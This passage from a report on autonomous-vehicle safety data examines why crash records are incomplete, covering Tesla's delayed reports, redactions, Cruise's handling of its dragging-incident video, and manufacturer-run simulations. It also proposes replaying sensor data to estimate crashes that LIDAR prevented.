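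The list of known crashes is also incomplete. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because the company had submitted many crash reports several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson identified three more deaths in crashes where Tesla had reported that one of its driver-assistance systems was on (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). Redactions in the federal records prevent researchers from assigning those crashes to any row of the table.

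Investigators also depend on companies for much of their evidence. Exponent worked from data that Cruise supplied, and the public version of its report redacts many pages of detail on what the software perceived. A law firm hired by Cruise found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. In those meetings, Cruise's staff played or tried to play the full video but didn't point out the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Without the full video, the case would have looked like an unavoidable collision caused by another driver.

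Claims about whether a system would have changed a crash's outcome need particular care when they come from its manufacturer. Volvo ran the simulation in which its system avoided the Tempe crash, and Tesla estimated that its update might have affected three of nine crashes. Either result could be right, but an independent investigator would need the raw sensor recordings to repeat the analysis.

The largest gap in crash and recall records is the crashes that LIDAR helped prevent. When LIDAR detects a pedestrian whom the cameras missed and the car stops, no one files a report, and the public learns of the event only if the company chooses to show it, for instance at a conference. Companies with several types of sensor could count these events by replaying their recordings without the LIDAR data and checking how often the car would have failed to brake for a real person. The replay would need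 a detector trained to work well with cameras alone, because removing LIDAR data from a network trained on both would exaggerate LIDAR's value.
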